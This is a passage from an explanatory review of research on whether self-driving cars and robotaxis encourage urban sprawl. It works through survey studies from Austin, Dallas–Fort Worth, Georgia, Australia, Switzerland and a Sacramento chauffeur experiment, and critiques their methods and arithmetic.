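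It is also hard to tell whether a neighbourhood itself affects interest in self-driving cars. If downtown residents are keener on robotaxis, that could be because robotaxis are useful downtown or because people who like new gadgets choose to live there.

### Separating the person from the place

To separate the effect of neighbourhood from the effect of people's tastes, Bhat and Mondal (2024), in *Travel Mode Choice Model for Mega-Regions in an Autonomous Driving World*, estimated tastes, neighbourhoods, car ownership and travel choices in a joint model. They inferred tastes from how strongly people agreed with six statements. Three statements about the environment, including one on willingness to see higher gas taxes, give a "green" score. The other three give a "luxury" score and cover wanting the latest technology, wanting a spacious home even if it is far from public transport, and liking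 the idea of owning a car.

With the other terms left out, two of the model's equations are

dense = 0.122 × green − 0.441 × luxury + age, income and so on + chance

cars = −0.634 × green + 0.241 × luxury − 0.116 × dense + age, income and so on + chance

Each equation produces a score. A person whose first score passes a cut-off lives in a dense neighbourhood, and a higher second score means more cars in the household. Because the tastes appear in both equations, Ana's dislike of driving can account for her single car, and the −0.116 measures only the effect of the neighbourhood itself. A third set of equations, built the same way, covers how people travel.

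The results depend heavily on measuring tastes well, and two of the luxury statements nearly describe the outcomes. Someone who has just bought a big suburban house and a second car will probably agree with both, whatever they thought before.

### What people in Austin ranked

The answers come from a 2019 online survey, which the organisers advertised partly through social media and offered gift cards for completing. After Bhat and Mondal removed incomplete and inconsistent answers, 928 of 1,127 respondents remained. Of these, 61% were under 30, half were students and 61% had no job. The 228 who counted as living in dense neighbourhoods had more than ten people per acre around them, about twice the city average. Many of Austin's densest blocks surround the university.

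Bhat and Mondal argue that this skew should not distort their estimates of how one variable affects another. This is reasonable if students respond to a neighbourhood as other people do. For car ownership that seems doubtful, since giving up a car is much easier near campus than with two children and a job across town.

Each respondent imagined a future with self-driving cars and ranked seven ways of making one trip, given the time and cost of each. The trip was for shopping, eating out, socialising or getting to the airport, never for work. The options were a private vehicle, a bicycle, public transport and four kinds of ride-hailing (with or without a human driver, alone or with strangers). More than 70% put the private vehicle first.

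The private vehicle option covered both human-driven and self-driving vehicles. The survey team had planned to list these two separately, but people in the pilots found nine options too many to rank, so the team merged these two and dropped walking. The study therefore can't show whether people in spread-out places are keener to own a self-driving car, though ownership is the kind of use that matters most to someone considering a home farther out.

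It does separate out robotaxis, and there Bhat and Mondal found no detectable effect of living in a dense neighbourhood, whether the passenger rode alone or shared. (Their text says that dense living made human-driven ride-hailing more appealing, but their table of estimates has no such effect.) Personal traits made more difference. Converted to dollars in the same way as the Sydney weights, the traits change the appeal of riding alone in a robotaxi, compared with public transport, by these amounts:

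| Trait | Equivalent change in fare |
|---|---|
| Luxury score one point higher (roughly one standard deviation) | $1.65 in favour |
| Undergraduate degree | $1.27 in favour |
| Graduate degree | $0.92 in favour |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | $0.83 in favour |
| Green score one point higher | $0.70 against |
| Woman | $0.82 against |
| Over 50 | $0.86 against |
| Dense neighbourhood | No detectable effect |

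Dense living did make the private vehicle less appealing, by the equivalent of about $0.82 a trip, and the bicycle more appealing, by about $1.49. So the survey could detect neighbourhood effects of around a dollar, but it could easily have missed one of 30 cents.

Density can also affect interest in robotaxis indirectly, through car ownership. People with more cars at home were less willing to share a ride, by about $0.60 per car, with or without a human driver. If moving somewhere dense leads a household to give up 0.29 of a car on average, as Bhat and Mondal estimate, willingness to share a robotaxi would rise by about 17 cents, which would hardly change anyone's plans.

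These respondents valued an hour of travel time at about $32 for every travel option they ranked. Bhat and Mondal used one value because separate estimates for each option barely differed, so there is little sign here that people expected time to pass more easily in a robotaxi. But passengers in a taxi with a human driver don't have to drive either, and the study merged private vehicles into one option, which prevents the comparison that would test whether people value relief from driving.

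### The 29% that is really 0.29 of a car

By the study's estimates, moving a person from a less dense to a dense neighbourhood would cut car ownership by roughly 14%, not the figure of about 29% given in the abstract and in the paper version, Mondal and Bhat's *Investigating Residential Built Environment Effects on Rank-Based Modal Preferences and Auto-Ownership*. In the chapter that derives the number, Bhat and Mondal explain that if 100 random people moved, there would be 29 fewer vehicles among them. The lower percentage follows because the average household in the sample had about 2.1 cars.

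Even 0.29 may be too high. Dense living lowers the car-ownership score by 0.116, and the cut-offs between one number of cars and the next are roughly one point apart, so dense living should remove about a tenth of a car.

The study is more useful for what happened to the estimate as the treatment of tastes changed:

| What the model assumes | Fewer cars per household | Share ranking private vehicle first | Share ranking bicycle first |
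|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes play no part | 0.34 | 4.2% lower | 9.9% higher |
| Tastes shape choices, never the reverse | 0.24 | 2.3% lower | 6.7% higher |
| Tastes and choices can be linked both ways | 0.29 | 3.1% lower | 8.0% higher |

The top row ignores self-selection and shows the largest effect, as the story of Ana and Ben suggests. The middle row uses the usual correction for self-selection, which made the effect look too small. Bhat and Mondal object to that correction.

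Ben's case illustrates their reasoning. After a year of walking to the shops, he has come to like the idea of a smaller carbon footprint, and he agrees with the survey's green statements as firmly as Ana does. The usual model assumes that attitudes come first, so it treats Ben as someone who chose a dense neighbourhood because he already cared about the environment. It therefore attributes his lack of a car to his tastes, when the building was the reason. If the data include enough people like Ben, the correction for self-selection underestimates the neighbourhood's effect.

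The more flexible model allows the unexplained part of each taste to be correlated with the unexplained part of each choice. Five such links were detectable. For instance, people who were greener than the ordinary equations predicted were also somewhat more likely than predicted to live in dense areas. Allowing for these links reduced the part due to self-selection from 0.10 of a car to 0.02, and attributed 0.03 to the two-way links and 0.29 to the neighbourhood.

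The neighbourhood arguably accounts for some of that 0.03 as well. If living in the building made Ben more environmentally minded, and that kept him from replacing the car, then the building was a cause of that decision too. But something the survey didn't measure, such as a partner who hates driving, could also explain the links. Bhat and Mondal have answers from only one point in time, so they don't know what Ben thought before he moved. They chose the direction of cause partly by checking which version fitted the data better, and they accept that they would learn more by following people over time.

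Dense neighbourhoods probably do lead some households to own fewer cars, since the estimate stays well above zero in every row. The study did not detect an effect for robotaxis, but it covered mostly young people and trips other than commuting.

### Distance from work and willingness to pay

*How Do Land Use Patterns Affect Ownership and Use of Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Nodjomian and Kockelman, 2019) covers private self-driving cars, which the Austin survey merged with another category. It uses two national surveys from 2017, with 1,423 and 2,588 usable responses, and matches each respondent's zip code to federal data on housing density, jobs, roads and transit. The smaller survey also asked how far people lived from work or school, downtown and a grocery store.

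The strongest reported predictor of interest in owning or leasing a self-driving car was access to jobs. An increase of one standard deviation in the jobs reachable by transit within 45 minutes reportedly lowers interest by 50% of a standard deviation, more than twice the effect of age. But multiplying the printed weight by the spread in jobs reachable by transit gives only about 8%. The 50% figure results only from using the spread in jobs reachable by car, which is more than six times as large. Either the variable is mislabelled or the reported effect is far too big, and with a p-value of 0.12 it could be chance in any case.

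Road density is the best-supported predictor among the neighbourhood features. Interest was 0.15 standard deviations higher in areas with about three-quarters more road than average. This association is slightly weaker than those for being male or younger, and slightly stronger than that for household income. Since dense road networks are mostly in cities, this suggests that city residents are more interested in self-driving cars.

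Willingness to pay shows the opposite pattern. Among people willing to pay anything extra for full self-driving, the printed weights imply that living ten miles farther from downtown was associated with being willing to pay about 21% more, and living ten miles farther from work or school with about 9% more. Together, these imply roughly a third more for someone ten miles farther from both. People who lived farther out also expected to use self-driving mode for more of their time on the road.

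These results can both be right. People in areas with more roads were also more likely to be willing to pay something at all, so city residents may be more likely to want the car, while people with long drives want it more strongly. We would expect the stronger interest among people with long drives from the rent-and-commute calculation. If self-driving reduces the burden of each hour of commuting by $6, someone who commutes 15 hours a month gains $90, and someone who commutes 40 hours gains $240.

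Nodjomian and Kockelman's tables don't consistently support another finding, on which they put more weight, that people in neighbourhoods with a poor mix of homes, shops and workplaces are keener on self-driving cars. One of their measures, which approaches 1 where the mix is good, is associated with more interest in owning a self-driving car. In the larger survey, two measures of good mix have opposite associations with whether people see many benefits in self-driving cars, and that model fits the answers very poorly.

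The analysis adjusted for age, sex, income and similar traits, but not for attitudes, so it still doesn't separate people like Ana from people like Ben. This could bias the distance results in either direction. People who love cars may live far out and pay more for any new feature in one, which would exaggerate the effect of distance. But people who don't mind driving may also live far out, and they gain the least from not having to drive, which would hide part of the effect. A survey that asked movers the same questions before and after they moved would help resolve this.

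### Who rides in robotaxis now

Almost nobody had ridden in a self-driving car in 2017, and most people still haven't. About 7% of 8,567 US adults surveyed in February and March 2026 had done so (Batur and Pendyala, *America meets the self-driving car*). In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults that February, the figure was 5% (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

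The riders look similar to the people who favoured robotaxis in Austin. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in a robotaxi, compared with 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree. The figures were 12.6% for the highest-income households and 3.4% for the lowest, and 10.2% for men and 4.1% for women. Only 1.1% of people aged 65 or over had ridden in one.

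Nearly 72% of riders also said they would be comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, compared with 21% of everyone else. Some of that gap must come from another kind of self-selection, because nervous people don't book a ride. The Dutch passengers, though few, are better evidence of how a ride affects people because they answered questions both before and after it.

The evidence suggests that city residents are more open to self-driving cars. A University of California San Diego study of 4,631 adults found that people in rural and non-metropolitan areas were less inclined to adopt them, according to KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026). *Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco* reports that, from September 2023 to August 2024, rides were more common in neighbourhoods that were walkable and had many jobs and mixed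 land uses, and less common in neighbourhoods that officials class as disadvantaged.

Those counts record where rides began and ended, not where the riders lived. If a commuter takes a train from the suburbs to downtown San Francisco and a robotaxi for the last mile, the counts include two trip ends downtown and none in the suburb. Offices and restaurants attract all kinds of taxis, and in the San Francisco analysis, largely the same features predicted ordinary ride-hailing.

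A more basic obstacle is that people can ride only where a company operates. LABarometer, a University of Southern California survey, questioned 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA* reports that about 5% had taken a driverless ride in the past year and about 28% had used ride-hailing apps. Waymo did not serve the San Fernando Valley, the San Gabriel Valley or most of the rest of the county, so we can't infer what people in Pasadena want from the fact that a resident has never taken a robotaxi from home. The 5% also amounts to only about 64 riders, too few to compare neighbourhoods.

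Two kinds of selection affect the robotaxi figures. Residents choose where to live, and operators choose where to run their cars, presumably where they expect plenty of paying passengers. If an operator starts in dense, well-off districts, its riders will be urban and well-off even if suburban commuters would have been keener customers.

Evidence from California suggests that some people farther out use Waymo for longer trips once it is available to them. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim (2026) analysed Waymo's reports to the state from August 2023 to December 2025, which cover nearly 14 million trips. The average passenger trip grew longer from the middle of 2025, which he thinks is likely due to expansion into lower-density suburbs and the start of freeway rides. Whether these passengers are commuting is unknown, and Waymo has since suspended the freeway rides.

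A researcher could learn much more by surveying the same households before and after a service area expands to include them, along with similar households just outside the new boundary. Trip records by neighbourhood would make this easier. California collects such data, but Abdelhalim found the public version heavily redacted because the operators claim confidentiality, so he had to use monthly statewide totals.

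## Dallas–Fort Worth and other places: who says they would move farther out

The Austin and national surveys compared people by where they live now. Researchers have also asked people directly whether a self-driving car would lead them to move. The share who say they might move farther out ranges from about 11% in Georgia to nearly half in Istanbul, and much of that variation seems to come from how researchers asked the question.

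The most alarming forecast comes from Dallas–Fort Worth. *On Investigating the Potential Effects of Private Autonomous Vehicle Use* (Moore, Lavieri and colleagues, 2020) estimates that privately owned self-driving cars would lower the value of travel time by about 30%, and that cities such as Dallas could spread by up to 68%. A round city that grew by 68% in every direction would cover nearly three times as much land. The 68% estimate is far too high, but the 30% is plausible, although the arithmetic behind it is wrong.

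### Three questions for 1,607 commuters

In the autumn of 2017, Moore and colleagues surveyed 1,607 people who worked outside the home. They sent the survey through mailing lists, the largest of which was for toll-road users, who already pay to save time. About 76% of respondents had a university degree, compared with 34% of the region's commuters. About 61% lived in households with incomes of $100,000 or more, and 73% owned their homes. Their average commute was 33.5 minutes each way, compared with 27 for the region.

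The survey asked respondents to imagine that they owned "a car with no steering wheel that operates like a personal chauffeur" and no longer had to watch the traffic on the way to work. It also offered them a 90-second animation about the technology. The first question was "Would you consider moving farther from your work location?" The survey then asked whether they would consider changing their work location and how much longer they would be willing to commute.

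About 33% would consider moving home, 34% would consider changing where they work, and 22% would consider both. About 70% would accept a longer commute:

| Would consider moving | People | Not a minute more | Up to 10 minutes more | 10–20 minutes more | Over 20 minutes more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home and job | 350 | 1% | 15% | 39% | 45% |
| Home only | 178 | 6% | 25% | 40% | 28% |
| Job only | 196 | 27% | 40% | 23% | 9% |
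| Neither | 883 | 47% | 33% | 13% | 7% |
| Everyone | 1,607 | 30% | 29% | 23% | 18% |

More than half of the people who would not change their home or job still said they would accept a longer commute. Their reasons are unclear, since they would get nothing in return. They may have been thinking of heavier traffic, or may have meant only that the ride would bother them less.

The question also didn't say how much rent people would save by moving or how much the car would cost. The saving is the only reason to move in the rent-and-commute sum, so a person who would move for $500 a month but not for $50 had to guess which the researchers meant before answering yes or no. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have assumed that a self-driving car costs no more than an ordinary one.

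### Who would consider moving

The model uses scores and cut-offs like those in the Austin study, and its published weights give the chance that a particular person says yes. Take a male employee aged 45 or over with an undergraduate degree, who owns a home in the suburbs, seldom works from home and has average attitudes to technology and travel time. The model gives him a 33% chance of saying he would consider moving farther from work. Changing one trait at a time gives these results:

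| Change | Chance of considering a move |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Rents instead of owning | 47% |
| More interested in using travel time (by one standard deviation) | 50% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 39% |
| Works from home at least once a week | 36% |
| Lives in a central or rural area instead of a suburb | 27% |

Renters are much more likely than owners to say they would move farther out, plausibly because an owner has to sell a house, pay the fees and possibly give up a cheap mortgage, while a renter can wait for the lease to end. Moore and colleagues add that owners may more often have children, which the survey did not record.

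The 39% for younger people was calculated using average attitudes, so it understates the gap between the age groups. People under 35 were more at ease with technology and more interested in using their travel time. With those differences included, the younger man's chance rises to about 50%.

Moore and colleagues are worried by the suburban result because it suggests that people who already live far out would move even farther. They think suburban residents may be less satisfied with where they live. But the comparison group combines downtown residents with people in small towns and the countryside, who may have no reason to move farther out, so the result does not show that suburban residents are more inclined to move out than downtown residents.

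The effect of working from home is small and could be due to chance, but it agrees with the German survey, in which people minded commuting time less if they went to the office less often. Only about a fifth of the sample worked from home at least weekly in 2017, so a repeat of the survey today could measure the effect much better.

Interest in using travel time seems to matter most, but the measure is partly circular. It combines two statements: that self-driving cars are appealing because they allow better use of travel time, and that the respondent would not mind a longer commute if they could use the time productively. The 54% who agreed with the second statement had nearly answered the question about commuting longer. Moore and colleagues recognised the problem and allowed for unmeasured links between the attitude and the answers. They found none for this attitude, but the two questions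 still overlap.

Respondents who already commuted for 30 minutes or more were less willing to add time, as were those who feel uncomfortable reading in a moving vehicle. The two effects were about the same size. The second result gives some support to Singleton's point about carsickness, from people who were thinking about their own commute.

### From extra minutes to the value of travel time

Moore and colleagues derived the 30% fall in the value of travel time from these answers. They first converted each answer to a number, so "up to 10 minutes" became 5 minutes, "10 to 20" became 15, "20 to 30" became 25, and anything longer became 35. They then used the model to estimate how much extra time each of the 1,607 people would accept if they moved home, job, both or neither.

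On average, the extra time is 5.9 minutes for people who would move neither and 13.9 minutes for people who would move at least one. Averaging the answers directly gives 5.5 and 15.5 minutes. These figures use the midpoint of each answer band, which may be too low. The question asked how much longer people would be willing to commute, so some who ticked "up to 10 minutes" presumably meant 10. Using the top of each band instead, and 40 minutes for the open-ended one, raises the direct average for people who would move neither from 5.5 to 8.1 minutes.

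Moore and colleagues then divided each person's extra minutes by that person's current commute and averaged the percentages. The average is 29.7% for people who move neither home nor job. The researchers treat a 29.7% longer commute as equivalent to a 29.7% fall in the value of travel time.

That step is a mistake. Suppose a commuter would be just as well off with a longer ride in a self-driving car as with the present drive. If *v* is the value of an hour in the ordinary car, *w* its value in the self-driving car, *t* the present travel time and *x* the proportional increase, then

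v × t = w × t × (1 + x)

so the fall in the value of travel time is

1 − w/v = x / (1 + x)

For an increase of 29.7%, the fall is 0.297/1.297, or about 23%.

The error grows with the size of the increase. Suppose a woman with a 20-minute commute would accept 25 more minutes, an increase of 125%. If her value of travel time fell by the same 125%, it would be negative, and she would pay to make the trip longer. The formula above gives a fall of 56%, which is large but possible.

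Even 23% may be too high, because the percentages are averages over people with very different commutes. Five extra minutes on a 10-minute trip is a 50% increase, and a few people with such short trips can raise the average a lot. If someone with the average 33.5-minute commute accepts 5.9 more minutes, that implies a fall of only 15%.

The survey also didn't allow answers below zero extra minutes. Nearly half of the people who would stay put chose "not a single minute more", and some of them may dislike the idea of a self-driving car so much that they would want a shorter trip in one. Counting those people as zero makes the average relief look larger than it is.

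Running costs have the opposite effect. A longer commute usually uses more fuel, so a commuter who took this into account would accept fewer extra minutes than the relief alone would justify. In the worked example, an hour of driving cost $7 to run and the driver valued it at $20. At those figures, a person who accepts 29.7% more travel must value an hour in the self-driving car at about $13.80, a fall of 31%. The published 30% could therefore be about right if people had running costs in mind, but nobody asked them whether they did.

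A cut of between 15% and 30% fits the Dallas answers best. This is more than the 5% from the preferred Sydney model but well below the 50% that many modellers assumed. Moore and colleagues care most about the comparison with the 50% figure, and their criticism of the simulations on that point still holds after the correction.

### From extra minutes to a larger city

The 68% comes from the same calculation for people who would move home, job or both. Their 13.9 extra minutes are, on average, 67.7% of their present commutes. Moore and colleagues take this as the upper end of how much a city like Dallas could spread, reasoning that most jobs there are near the centre while people have been moving towards the edge.

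Averaging percentages is more misleading here. If two commuters travel 10 and 60 minutes and each accepts 10 minutes more, their increases are 100% and 17%, which average 58%. But their total commuting grows from 70 minutes to 90, an increase of 29%. The size of a city is more closely related to the total. Dividing the 13.9 minutes by the average commute of 33.5 minutes gives 41%, not 68%.

The figure also excludes the 55% of the sample who would stay put, and it includes people who would change jobs but not homes.

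A fairer upper limit counts only the extra minutes accepted by people who would consider moving, and averages them over everyone. Those 528 people would accept a commute about 18.3 minutes longer on average. Spread over all 1,607 respondents, that comes to 6.0 minutes each, or 18% of the average commute. Dallas would reach this limit only if everyone who would consider moving did so and used every extra minute they said they would accept. If a third of them did, the average commute would grow by 6%.

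Moore and colleagues acknowledge that considering a move differs from making one, and say in a footnote that they should probably have asked "will you relocate". They also note that households usually choose a home together, while the survey asked individuals. About 72% of respondents lived with at least one other worker. If two partners each had a 33% chance of saying yes and their answers were independent, both would say yes in 11% of couples. Partners tend to think alike, so the real share should be between 11% and 33%.

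Converting extra minutes into miles is also uncertain. People could cover more ground per extra minute on an open freeway at the edge of the region than near the centre, which would make the spread larger than the increase in time suggests. New traffic would make it smaller. Moving farther from work does not necessarily mean moving outward, since someone with a job in an outer suburb could do it by moving downtown.

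Other people will live in the homes that commuters leave when they move farther out. A city spreads when builders put up more homes at its edge, and how many they build depends on land, prices and population growth, which a survey of commuters can't measure.

### How the question changes the answer

The other surveys differ considerably in the answers people could give. In *Are We Ready to Embrace Connected and Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Bansal and Kockelman (2017) gave Texas respondents arguments for living farther out and for living in the city before asking about moving. They told respondents that self-driving cars might lead some people to live farther from the centre, work and school, while people in the city could give up their own cars and use a shared fleet at about $1.50 a mile.

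*Will autonomous vehicles change residential location and vehicle ownership?* (Kim, Mokhtarian and Circella, 2020) surveyed people across Georgia. It asked them to assume that every car drives itself, costs as much as a car does today and is at least as safe. Respondents then chose one of three answers: they would move closer to the places they travel to most, a self-driving car would not influence them to move, or they would move to a more attractive place even if it was farther away.

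An Australian survey, *Assessing the Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Sprawl* (2024), described a future society with private and shared self-driving cars, automated public transport and deliveries, and better paths for walking and cycling. The description was based on interviews with 52 experts. Respondents said whether, in that society, they would stay in a similar area or move to an urban, suburban or regional one.

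The remaining surveys focused on moving farther away. *Potential Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Sprawl* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) asked drivers in China and the United States how likely they would be to consider living farther from the nearest city or from their most frequent destination. *A preliminary study of the potential impact of autonomous vehicles* (Carrese, Nigro and colleagues, 2019) studied moves from the centre to the suburbs by asking residents of Rome whether they would relocate. *Early Perspectives* (Sadeghpour and Beyazıt, 2024) asked respondents in Istanbul about a home that was farther away but more convenient and possibly more affordable.

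| Survey | Respondents | Possible answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 3,106 adults in Georgia, 2017–18 | Closer, no influence, or farther but more attractive | 11% farther, 12% closer, 77% no influence |
| *Assessing the Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Sprawl* | 1,078 Australian adults | Similar area, urban, suburban or regional | 11% to lower density, 6% to higher, 84% similar area |
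| Bansal and Kockelman | 1,088 Texans | Move home or not, with arguments for both directions | 81.5% would not move |
| Guan and colleagues, United States | Car drivers | How likely to consider moving farther | 29.8% likely |
| Moore and colleagues | 1,607 Dallas–Fort Worth commuters, 2017 | Consider moving farther from work: yes or no | 33% yes |
| Carrese and colleagues | 201 residents of Rome | Willing to relocate: yes or no | About 40% yes |
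| Guan and colleagues, China | Car drivers | How likely to consider moving farther | 42.3% likely |
| Sadeghpour and Beyazıt | 334 people in Istanbul, 2021 | Five points from very unlikely to very likely | Nearly 48% likely or very likely |

In the three surveys that let people choose between moving in either direction and staying, about four in five or more would stay. When surveys asked whether people would consider moving farther, about a third or more said yes. National differences can't explain all of this gap, because four of the surveys took place in the United States, two of them in Texas. In one Texas survey, at most 18.5% of respondents planned to move in any direction, while in the other, 33% of Dallas commuters would consider moving farther from work.

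Part of that gap may come from who answered, but wording seems the more likely explanation for most of it. The Dallas sample had larger shares of homeowners and older people, who were less willing to move, but also of graduates, who were more willing, so these differences would push the result in opposite directions.

Saying you would "consider" a move takes little commitment, since a person can consider moving to the country for years without doing it. The Georgia question instead required people to say where they would like to live, and one of the answers exactly described those with no wish to move.

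Mentioning a reward does not by itself produce a high figure. Only 11% chose the farther option in Georgia, although it came with a more attractive location, much as the Istanbul question mentioned convenience and perhaps a lower price. Istanbul differs in other ways. One traffic index that Sadeghpour and Beyazıt cite ranked it the most congested city in the world in 2021, and nearly 70% of their respondents commuted mainly by public transport. Their online sample was also small.

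The Australian survey could have missed some moves. A family that left one suburb for another ten miles farther out would still live in a similar area and so count among the 84%. In Dallas, the same family would count as moving farther from work. The Australian survey also described city life as more pleasant, which probably led some people to say they would stay in town.

No survey tested how much the wording matters by randomly assigning people in the same sample to different versions of the question. A survey could give one group the Dallas question, another the three answer choices from Georgia, and a third a question that states a rent saving of $200 or $500 a month.

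Georgia's result raises a larger problem for the Dallas forecast, because a questionnaire that asks only about moving farther away cannot detect moves closer in. In Georgia, slightly more people would move closer to their usual destinations than farther away, so the two groups roughly cancel out in number. They might not cancel out in distance, which the survey did not ask about. In Australia, where respondents could choose either direction, the share choosing lower density was five percentage points larger than the share choosing higher density.

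Some respondents said they would move closer to work, which is a little strange because a self-driving car makes distance easier to bear. Kim and colleagues point out that such a car could spare people in dense areas the trouble of parking, and that shared cars would work better there. Consistent with this, households with fewer cars than adults were more likely to choose "closer". But some respondents, whether they chose "closer" or "farther", may just have been saying where they would like to live, with or without the car.

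Carrese and colleagues used answers to their Rome survey to predict who would leave the city centre, then simulated the resulting traffic. In the simulation, suburban commuters took about 12% longer to reach the centre, while trips within the city became about 10% quicker. The researchers warn that the sample was very small and that the work ignored housing costs, travel times and fares, which are most of the things a person would consider before leaving the centre.

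### Who would go, and for what

Younger people were more willing to move in Dallas and Australia, and in the pooled Georgia results they were more likely to want a change of some kind, including a move closer. The Australian survey suggests housing tenure as one reason, since younger people more often rent. That agrees with the large effect of renting in Dallas. In Istanbul, renters were less likely than owners to be enthusiastic about moving and more likely to be undecided, but the first of these differences is weak enough to be chance. (Sadeghpour and Beyazıt accepted results with up to a one-in-five probability of arising by chance.)

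The surveys differ on which neighbourhoods people would leave. In Dallas, suburban residents were keener to move. In Australia, city residents were more likely than suburban ones to want to live somewhere less dense. In Georgia, city residents were more likely to say they would move in either direction, which suggests that some want more of the city and others want to leave it.

*Will Automated Vehicles Drive You to Move?* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of Kentucky residents, found that people who were comfortable with full automation and knew more about it were more willing to relocate. This was especially true of men, city residents and older people with higher incomes, which is hard to reconcile with the results on age elsewhere. In the Australian survey, attitude to self-driving cars had no detectable connection with moving. If comfort with the technology matters, willingness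 to move could grow as more people ride in self-driving cars, which would make the 2017 surveys out of date.

Of the Australians who would move to a less dense area, 38% wanted more space, 27% said it would be easier to travel farther, and 25% said they could relax on the way. Only 11% mentioned being productive during travel, which is about 13 people in the full sample of 1,078. People have long moved to the suburbs for more space, and a self-driving car would help them act on a wish they already had.

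A Swiss analysis, *The fear of urban sprawl through autonomous vehicles in commuting*, uses data on jobs and travel to argue that fears of sprawl are exaggerated because only a small share of the Swiss population could make active use of commuting time. That is plausible, since a nurse or a bricklayer can't do much of the job in a car, but it doesn't follow that the fears are exaggerated, because resting also makes a commute less of a burden. Among the Australians who would move outward, more than twice as many mentioned relaxing as mentioned being productive.

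In Georgia too, people who expected more changes in their daily lives from a self-driving car were more likely to choose a home farther away. Kim and colleagues asked people how likely the car was to change their habits, for instance by letting them sleep less at home and more in the car, eat meals on the way, or visit more distant shops and friends. They asked these questions before the one about moving so that respondents would think through the consequences first. This probably produced more considered answers, but it may also have suggested to respondents that a self-driving car ought to change their lives.

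### How much it takes to move people

Unlike these surveys, an older Swiss study, *Mobility Costs and Residence Location Choice* (Erath and Axhausen, 2009), put a price on moving. Erath and Axhausen were studying the opposite problem, whether much higher transport costs would push people towards city centres. They held 409 face-to-face interviews with households that had at least one car. The sample matched the Swiss population well, except for holders of one type of rail discount card.

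In the interview, respondents first worked out which cars and season tickets they would keep, and how far they would travel, under new prices and in different kinds of places. A computer showed them what each plan would cost. They then chose between pairs of their own plans, each tied to a home in the city centre, the wider urban area, the suburban belt or the countryside, with its housing costs and travel times.

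Car costs would have to rise a lot before people moved closer to the city. A household on an average income would accept an extra 463 francs a month before moving from the suburban belt into the urban area, and 2,040 francs a month before moving from the countryside to the city centre.

In the published Swiss weights, a franc of housing cost had more than twice the influence of a franc spent on the car. The result in Sydney was the opposite, but rents there hardly varied, while Swiss housing costs varied by hundreds of francs a month.

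The same weights give a price for moving outward, which is the direction that matters for self-driving cars. Dividing the reluctance to move by the weight on housing costs gives the saving a household on an average income would need each month:

| Move | Housing saving needed, francs a month |
|---|---|
| Urban area to suburban belt | About 320 |
| Suburban belt to countryside | About 400 |
| Urban area to countryside | About 1,180 |

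These sums are large compared with what a driver could gain by moving once they had a self-driving car. The driver in the worked example gained $80 a month by moving after a 30% cut in the value of travel time, and $160 after a 50% cut. If that driver's reluctance to move were worth 320 francs a month (the franc and the dollar were close to par in 2009), they would stay in both cases. They would move only if the car made travel time no burden at all, and even then the gain would barely exceed the reluctance.

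The weight on car costs calls for some caution about that comparison. If people do give a franc spent on driving less weight than a franc of rent, they will be too easily tempted by a cheap home with an expensive commute. The $140 in running costs would then discourage them less than it should. This would encourage people to move farther out with any kind of car, and would also make the price of a self-driving car less of an obstacle.

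People in the urban area may want a large discount to live in the countryside partly because they prefer the city and chose to live there, as Ana did in Austin. Some respondents told the interviewers that they were very unlikely to move and had trouble imagining how they would travel from somewhere else. Their answers may reflect unwillingness to consider a move more than the discount they would need. The study also failed to measure the effect of travel times reliably, because travel times were too closely correlated with the type of place.

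Most importantly, the figures describe people who already have a home and would have to leave it. Someone who has just taken a job in another city, or whose landlord is selling, has to move anyway, and a 30% cut in the value of travel time could determine which of two suburbs they choose. Erath and Axhausen cite earlier Swiss research in which people moved and changed jobs most often between the ages of 15 and 35, then settled down. People in Dallas were also most willing to live farther from work at these ages, so self-driving cars would probably affect where a few young households that are already moving choose to live each year, long before they led settled people to move. Measuring this would require surveying people who are already looking for a home.

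## Free chauffeurs, driver assistance and robotaxis: what people do

Surveys record what people expect to do in a self-driving car, which may not be what they would do. Researchers in California therefore gave households a chauffeur for a week or two and tracked where everyone went. Other evidence comes from Tesla owners, whose cars do part of the driving, and from the mileage Waymo reports to the state.

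When households had a free chauffeur, their vehicles covered 60% more miles, mostly because of longer outings and trips without the owners in the car. Tesla owners with driver assistance also seem to drive more. None of these researchers measured rents, house prices or moves, so their results are only indirect evidence about relocation.

### A week with a chauffeur

*Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* (Harb, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot with 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. In summer 2017, each had a chauffeur for 60 hours within one week. The chauffeur drove the household's own car, and could also take it out alone to collect laundry, fetch a friend or avoid paying for parking. The researchers compared that week with the weeks before and after. Total mileage rose by 83%, and one retiree went from 117 miles a week to 516.

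The main experiment followed in and around Sacramento between August 2019 and March 2020 (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022, *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*). It gave 34 households a chauffeur for one week and nine households a chauffeur for two, again for 60 hours a week. The 60% increase is in vehicle miles travelled, the total distance vehicles drive, including trips a self-driving car would make empty.

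| Change in the chauffeur weeks | All trips | Leaving out trips with only the chauffeur aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles travelled | +60% | +33% |
| Number of trips, by any means of travel | +25% | +3% (could be chance) |
| Average length of a trip in the household's vehicles | +14% | +17% |
| Trips of 20 miles or more | +75% | +50% |
| Evening trips | +20% | +5% (could be chance) |

People took only 5% more social and recreational trips, but those trips were 46% longer on average. According to *A Beauty or a Beast?*, a Berkeley dissertation on the experiment, half of the extra miles came from errands and journeys for friends and family, 40% from longer trips, and 10% from people who switched to the car from other ways of travelling.

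About 18% of all the miles in the chauffeur weeks had only the chauffeur aboard. Of these miles, 78% came from driving home after a drop-off or out to pick somebody up, rather than from shopping or collecting parcels. These drives therefore made up more than a third of the whole increase.

Suburban households increased their mileage by 75%, rural ones by 47% and urban ones by 34%. With only 43 households across the three groups, one unusual family can shift these figures a lot. But if the pattern is real, self-driving cars would add the most traffic where people already live far from the city centre, even if nobody moved.

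### Getting to work

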